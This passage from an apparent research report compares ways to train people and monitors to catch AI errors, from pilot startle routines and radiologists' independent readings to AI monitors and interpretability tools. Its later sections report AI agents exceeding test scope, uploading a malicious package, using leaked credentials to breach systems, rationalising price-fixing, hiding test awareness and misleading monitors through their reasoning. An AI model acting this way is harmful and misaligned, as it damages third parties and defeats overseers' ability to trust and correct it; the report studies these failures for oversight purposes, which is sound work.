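Pilots can learn routines like this quickly, but they seem to need practice. NLR taught such a routine to 40 volunteer pilots from the airline KLM within the time of a normal refresher session. Afterwards they were better at gathering information following an unexpected event, and classroom teaching plus simulator practice worked better than classroom teaching alone. The exercise focused on carrying out the routine properly, so it doesn't show that the pilots made better decisions.

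In *Testing the applicability of a checklist-based startle management method in the simulator*, 12 pilots who had practised COOL used the whole routine in 90% to 100% of test scenarios. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) taught 38 pilots a different routine by video, and only 18.4% used it. Many of those pilots thought it didn't suit the scenario, so the lack of practice may not be the only reason so few used it.

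A routine can also hinder pilots. The 12 pilots who used COOL sometimes had trouble dealing with an immediate threat before working through the steps. Others complained about the extra workload, so researchers tested a shorter version, Aviate-Breathe-Check, in *Easy as ABC*.

### Recording one's own reading first

A clinician can do the equivalent by reading the scan and recording her findings before she sees the AI's. She then doesn't have to recognise the AI's error as a known type. If she has found a haemorrhage herself, she will notice that the software hasn't marked it, whether the cause is an old weakness, a new scanner or a recent software update.

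In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without its marks, but seeing the marks cut that to 39%. If they had recorded their findings before seeing the marks and kept them all, they would presumably still have found about 71%.

However, people sometimes give up a correct answer they have already recorded. Before their training, participants in the experiment by He and colleagues did so 36% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. If breast radiologists abandoned the same share of their findings, their 71% would fall to about 45%, not much better than reading with the AI from the start. Radiologists are probably surer of their findings than people guessing whether a hotel review is fake. Still, a hospital might want a second reader to look before anyone drops a finding because the AI didn't mark it.

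Recording an answer first also helps in training. NLR cites work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that people who know how an event turned out judge it less surprising than it really was, and so underestimate how much they have to learn from it. A resident who sees an AI error together with the correct diagnosis may well think she would have caught it, but she can't think so if she has already written down that she agreed with the AI.

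### Cases, causes and routines compared

A course on AI errors can teach individual cases, the causes of failures or a routine for checking. The table compares how each might help with a failure that the course didn't include.

| What people learn | How it could help with a new failure | Evidence so far | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | The new failure reminds them of one they studied | Good when the failures are alike, weak when they are not | A few minutes per case, and new cases after each update |
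| Causes of failure | The new failure looks different but has a cause they know | Mixed, with more benefit for people who are good at the task | From a few minutes to two hours, with revision when the software changes |
| A checking routine | They gather their own evidence, whatever the failure | Pilots use routines that they have practised, but there is little direct evidence on new AI failures | Little time to learn, but extra time on every case |

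Training on past cases depends most on luck, since people often fail to recall a relevant case that looks different from the new failure on the surface. Knowing the causes of failures helps people catch more new ones, but only those whose causes are already understood. A routine requires neither a remembered case nor a known cause, so it has the best chance of catching a failure that nobody anticipated.

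Having radiologists record their own reading first also takes by far the most time. Suppose it adds 20 seconds per scan. At 100 scans a day and 220 working days a year, that is about 122 hours a year for each radiologist, compared with two hours for a workshop. A hospital that bought the AI to save time may not accept that. It could require the routine only for some scans, such as those where a missed finding would do the most harm, or only for a few weeks after each update.

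People also tend to skip routines when they are busy. A hospital could prevent this by having the software hide the AI's result until the radiologist has entered her own reading, but she could still enter a careless one to get past the screen.

The three can support each other. For example, experiencing two misses made the Berlin students check the spacecraft's readings more often. Perhaps the best use of a failure library is to give people a reason to follow a routine and something to practise it on. A resident who has overlooked three haemorrhages in a session because the software didn't mark them has a better reason to search the next unmarked scan than one who has only heard a warning.

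### From the cockpit to the clinic

Results from aviation probably overstate what training can do for clinicians, because an AI that misses a tumour gives no sign that something is wrong. In the Delft test, by contrast, all 20 pilots said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. They still had to work out what was wrong and how to land.

Similarly, Keith and Frese found a clear benefit from error management training on tasks where people could see the results of their actions (0.56 standard deviations) but not on tasks where they couldn't (0.19, which could be due to chance). The difference between these effects fell just short of statistical significance. In one study of database searching, where it is hard to tell whether a search has missed something, people with error management training did worse than people with close guidance, by 0.73 standard deviations.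 Radiologists at work often lack clear feedback too.

Pilots have similar trouble when they can't rely on their instruments. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 before it crashed in 2009. French investigators looked at 13 other Airbus crews who had the same problem. Four didn't recognise it, two mistook it for a different fault, and none connected it with the correct procedure.

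For a clinician, the nearest thing to an independent instrument is often her own reading of the scan. How much it helps depends on how good it is. Suppose an AI gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is the one in error is:

(AI's error rate × her accuracy) ÷ (AI's error rate × her accuracy + AI's accuracy × her error rate)

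| Clinician's own accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Share in which the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 68% |
| 85% | 220 | 39% |
| 70% | 340 | 21% |
| 50% | 500 | 10% |

A clinician who is right 95% of the time should take every disagreement with the AI seriously. If she is right only half the time, she is guessing, and a disagreement gives her no information, because the AI is wrong in 10% of cases whether or not she disagrees. In practice, the cases that confuse the AI often confuse people too, so disagreements will expose fewer of its errors than they would if the two made mistakes independently.

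A routine therefore helps less when a scan is harder to read, and it hardly works when the AI predicts something nobody can see, such as which patients will deteriorate overnight. The clinician can check whether the software had the right blood results and whether the patient looks ill, but she can't verify the prediction by studying the chart longer. To find out whether such a system has started to fail, the hospital has to record what happens to the patients and compare it with the AI's predictions.

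## Overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers

A clinician who reads scans well can often catch the software's errors by looking for herself. As AI improves, fewer people will be in that position. There are four reasons to expect error-exposure training to protect them less:

- Developers fix the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that people miss.
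- Models change faster than anyone can retrain their users.
- Someone who knows when to doubt the AI may still be unable to find the right answer.
- New abilities bring types of failure that no library contains.

Much of the recent evidence comes from outside medicine, from AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

### Fixing the errors that people notice

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases. People catch 80% of the 600 conspicuous errors and 20% of the 400 subtle ones. The developer then releases a version that makes 75% fewer conspicuous errors and 10% fewer subtle ones.

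| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 600 | 150 |
| Subtle errors | 400 | 360 |
| Share of all errors that people catch | 56% | 38% |
| Errors that people miss | 440 | 318 |
| Extra errors caught if a course raises the catch rate for conspicuous errors to 90% | 60 | 15 |

The new version is safer, but the course now helps only a quarter as much. A course on the subtle errors would help more, but failure libraries contain few such errors because people rarely notice them.

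Real development probably comes closest to this pattern when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters who overlook an error reward the answer that contains it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that AI reviewers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

Developers can also find errors that users miss. A company that sells mammography software can compare the software's results with cancers diagnosed later and fix misses that no radiologist noticed. The errors that remain aren't always harder to spot. Untrained people found some newer AI-generated faces easier to recognise as fake than older ones.

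### A yearly course and a faster model

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold between one annual course and the next.

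The types of error don't necessarily change ten times as fast. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model could take on much longer tasks while still making familiar mistakes. A hospital may also keep the same version of its X-ray software for a year or more, so the vendor's update schedule matters more to its staff than METR's trend. The mismatch is worse for people who supervise general-purpose models, which developers replace more often.

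Longer tasks are also harder to check. A radiologist might record her own reading of a scan in 20 seconds before she looks at the AI's. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, so someone who checked a task that long by first doing it herself would need more than three working days. In practice, she will check only parts of it and have to guess which are most likely to be wrong.

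People are still better than AI models at some kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A manager may therefore be unable to check an AI's code but still judge better than the AI whether the program was worth writing.

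### Doubting the AI without knowing the answer

In the Estonian experiment with ChatGPT, pupils who rejected wrong advice usually chose another wrong answer. Professionals can have similar trouble. OpenAI's study compared its AI reviewers with contractors who checked code for bugs. The contractors had reasonable programming experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on a task, but they lacked the specialist knowledge that some tasks required.

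The more accurate an AI is, the more selective its overseer has to be about rejecting its answers. Suppose an overseer is right on 70% of cases, whether or not the AI is right, and substitutes her own answer whenever she rejects the AI's. This improves the results only if more than 30% of the answers she rejects are wrong. If the AI errs on 10% of cases, she has to be about four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it errs on only 2%, she has to be 21 times as likely, so if she rejects 60% of its wrong answers, she can reject no more than about 3% of its right ones.

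But an overseer doesn't always need the right answer. Someone who suspects that an AI agent is about to damage a real computer system can stop it without knowing how to finish the task. A doctor in doubt can order another test or ask a specialist. Knowing when to doubt is still useful when people have time to stop and check. It is much less useful in an emergency, when the doctor has to choose a treatment immediately.

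### New failures and old ones in a new form

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

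In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Researchers later showed the same computer output to separate copies of the model, without the earlier part of the test. Those copies were much more likely to identify the output as coming from a real system.

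Anthropic says these incidents are not a new type of failure, although they look like one. It attributes them to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had recorded milder forms of both before. In a simulated business, for example, another Claude model had made excuses for fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical.

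A reviewer trained on the price-fixing case would already have seen one of the causes of the PyPI attack, but the two cases look so different that she might easily have missed the connection. Anthropic's staff seem to have had this difficulty. In July, the company reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote about its beliefs. The company had rushed to disclose the incidents, so the July report isn't a fair test of what well-trained reviewers can do.

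Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem either. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The company has now added one and thinks other gaps probably remain.

The trouble also occurred in exercises without a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

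These incidents are evidence that a familiar failure can appear where nobody has looked for it and do much more harm than before. They are only weak evidence that more capable models fail in entirely new ways.

### Rarer errors and lasting habits

If AI errors become rare enough, it may not matter much that people miss most of those that remain. In the invented example above, people caught a smaller share of the new version's errors but missed fewer in total, 318 compared with 440 for the old version. This comparison assumes that people use both versions equally often. If the new version handled 40% more cases, people would miss about as many errors as before.

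The harm from each error can also grow. Software that only reads scans can misread one patient's scan at a time, whereas an agent with stolen login details can damage systems its operators have never heard of. A low error rate is therefore more reassuring for a narrow medical product than for a general-purpose agent.

Good checking habits may also last longer than lessons about particular errors. In a Berlin study, one early failure made students check more thoroughly for a whole session, but nobody has shown that such a habit lasts through several generations of a model.

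Some habits should go out of date more slowly than others. Distrusting the software on surgical scars becomes a mistake as soon as the vendor fixes the problem. Requiring other evidence before accepting an AI's explanation of its own behaviour would have helped in July 2026, and no obvious update would make it a bad habit.

### AI reviewers trained on known errors

People can't read everything AI agents do. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of similar behaviour. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 4,500 working years. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts for a Claude model to review, and the search found no further incidents as severe as the four already known.

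The question about training also applies to AI reviewers. To train its code reviewer, CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then trained the model to write critiques that people rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, people usually preferred AI-written critiques to human ones.

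The errors CriticGPT found in ChatGPT's "flawless" training data are better evidence of transfer, because most of those tasks didn't involve code. But they don't show that practice with planted bugs produced the skill. General ability may explain much of CriticGPT's success outside code, because ordinary ChatGPT, which wasn't trained as a reviewer, also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. AI reviewers also report bugs that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than CriticGPT alone, while catching a similar number of real ones.

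In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) tested transfer between failure types more directly. They trained one neural network to predict when another would misidentify a photograph. The errors came from ordinary photographs, from photographs with added blur, noise or similar changes, and from adversarial images, which contain tiny alterations designed to fool the network.

Among networks trained on errors from a single type of image, those trained on adversarial images made the best predictions across all the types. Training on all three types was only marginally better. The researchers then trained their strongest predictor on one kind of adversarial image and tested it on nine kinds of image, eight of which it had not been trained on. The score averages the predictor's accuracy on the other network's right answers and its accuracy on the wrong ones, so a predictor can't do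 well by predicting that every answer is wrong.

| How to predict the errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess at random, using the network's usual accuracy | 50.1% |
| Expect an error unless the network's confidence is above 70% | 65.1% |
| Best earlier method | 66.7% |
| Han and Zhang's predictor | 70.4% |

This is real transfer, but it isn't strong enough to rely on. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer correctly judges 70.4% of the right answers and 70.4% of the wrong ones. The reviewer would flag about 316 cases, of which only 35 would be errors. Using the network's own confidence did almost as well. The types of error were also fairly similar to one another, since most of the images were altered versions of ordinary photographs.

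The choice of training examples greatly affected the results. In one comparison, a predictor trained on very slightly altered images scored 74.3%, while one trained on images with eight times as much alteration scored 49.7%, no better than chance. Han and Zhang attribute this to the slightly altered images being close to the boundary between what the network gets right and what it gets wrong. People may not learn the same way, but this is another reason to doubt that studying bizarre failures teaches them much about ordinary ones.

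An agent's own reasoning can also mislead the AI reviewers that now monitor agents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated, but they caught the other incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth.

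The copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the computer output were harder to mislead. It may therefore help to have an AI reviewer assess the evidence before reading the agent's reasoning, much as a radiologist can record her own findings before seeing the software's.

Anthropic's new live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. That is encouraging, but a test on known incidents can't show how well the monitors would catch failures that nobody has seen.

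### When models make the same mistakes

Han and Zhang also tested their predictors on a network with a different design from the one whose errors the predictors had learned. Most did nearly as well, which suggests that the two designs made similar errors after training on the same photographs. A reviewer may therefore remain useful after a model update, but a reviewer built like the AI it checks may get the same cases wrong.

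*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It accounted for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Similar mistakes can cancel out the benefit of better models. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions and a second model checks each answer by working it out independently. If both have an error rate of p, and the correlation between their errors is r, the share of questions that both get wrong is:

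p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table compares an older pair of models with a newer pair whose errors are rarer but more alike. The figures are invented.

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between their errors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First model's errors in 1,000 questions | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that the reviewer also makes | 28 | 31 |
| Share of errors caught | 72% | 38% |

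Both models now make half as many errors, yet slightly more errors get past the reviewer.

A less accurate reviewer can catch more errors than a more accurate one if its mistakes differ more from those of the model it is checking. Suppose a person gets 20% of the questions wrong, but her errors are unrelated to the newer model's. She would miss ten of that model's 50 errors. But she would also disagree with about 190 of its correct answers, compared with 19 for the AI reviewer, and someone would have to settle those disagreements. In practice, some questions are hard for both people and AI, so she would probably miss more than ten.

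AI companies often oversee their agents with AI monitors that are likely to share the agents' weaknesses. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that such monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents used inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside these companies and test whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent exceeding its permitted limits, and can themselves be trusted.

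### Safeguards besides training

Some safeguards can reveal a type of failure that nobody anticipated. A hospital can track how often its AI marks scans as abnormal and how often staff overrule it, then investigate when either figure changes. Such totals revealed the problems with the UK mammography software and the sepsis alert at Michigan. But they can miss errors that offset each other. If a new version misses 30 more pneumonias and raises 30 more false alarms, the number of alarms stays the same.

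Retesting each new version of an AI system on cases with known answers can find new types of error. If a new type of error affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, but rarer errors require larger samples.

Retesting a general-purpose model is harder because the model may recognise the test. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but they took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were correct, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a real setting.

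A hospital can also give a random sample of scans to a second reader who hasn't seen the AI's answer. This works for any type of error the reader can see, but rereading 5% of scans can catch at most about 5% of the errors that slipped through. The main benefit is that the hospital learns roughly how many errors it is missing.

Researchers can also look inside language models. Interpretability monitors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, so researchers don't have to rely on what it writes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic thinks such monitors are becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

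Many of these monitors depend on known examples, as a failure library does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to avoid this by using individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, as detectors without further training. The neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

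Another method translates activations into ordinary language, so researchers don't have to specify in advance what they are looking for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used this method to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions.

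Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

Companies can combine several imperfect monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with monitors of the model's activations, continues with AI reviewers and investigators, and ends with a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current activity, which could reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. People in such a system mostly see what the earlier layers pass on, so training can help them judge those cases but can't help them catch failures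 that never reach them.
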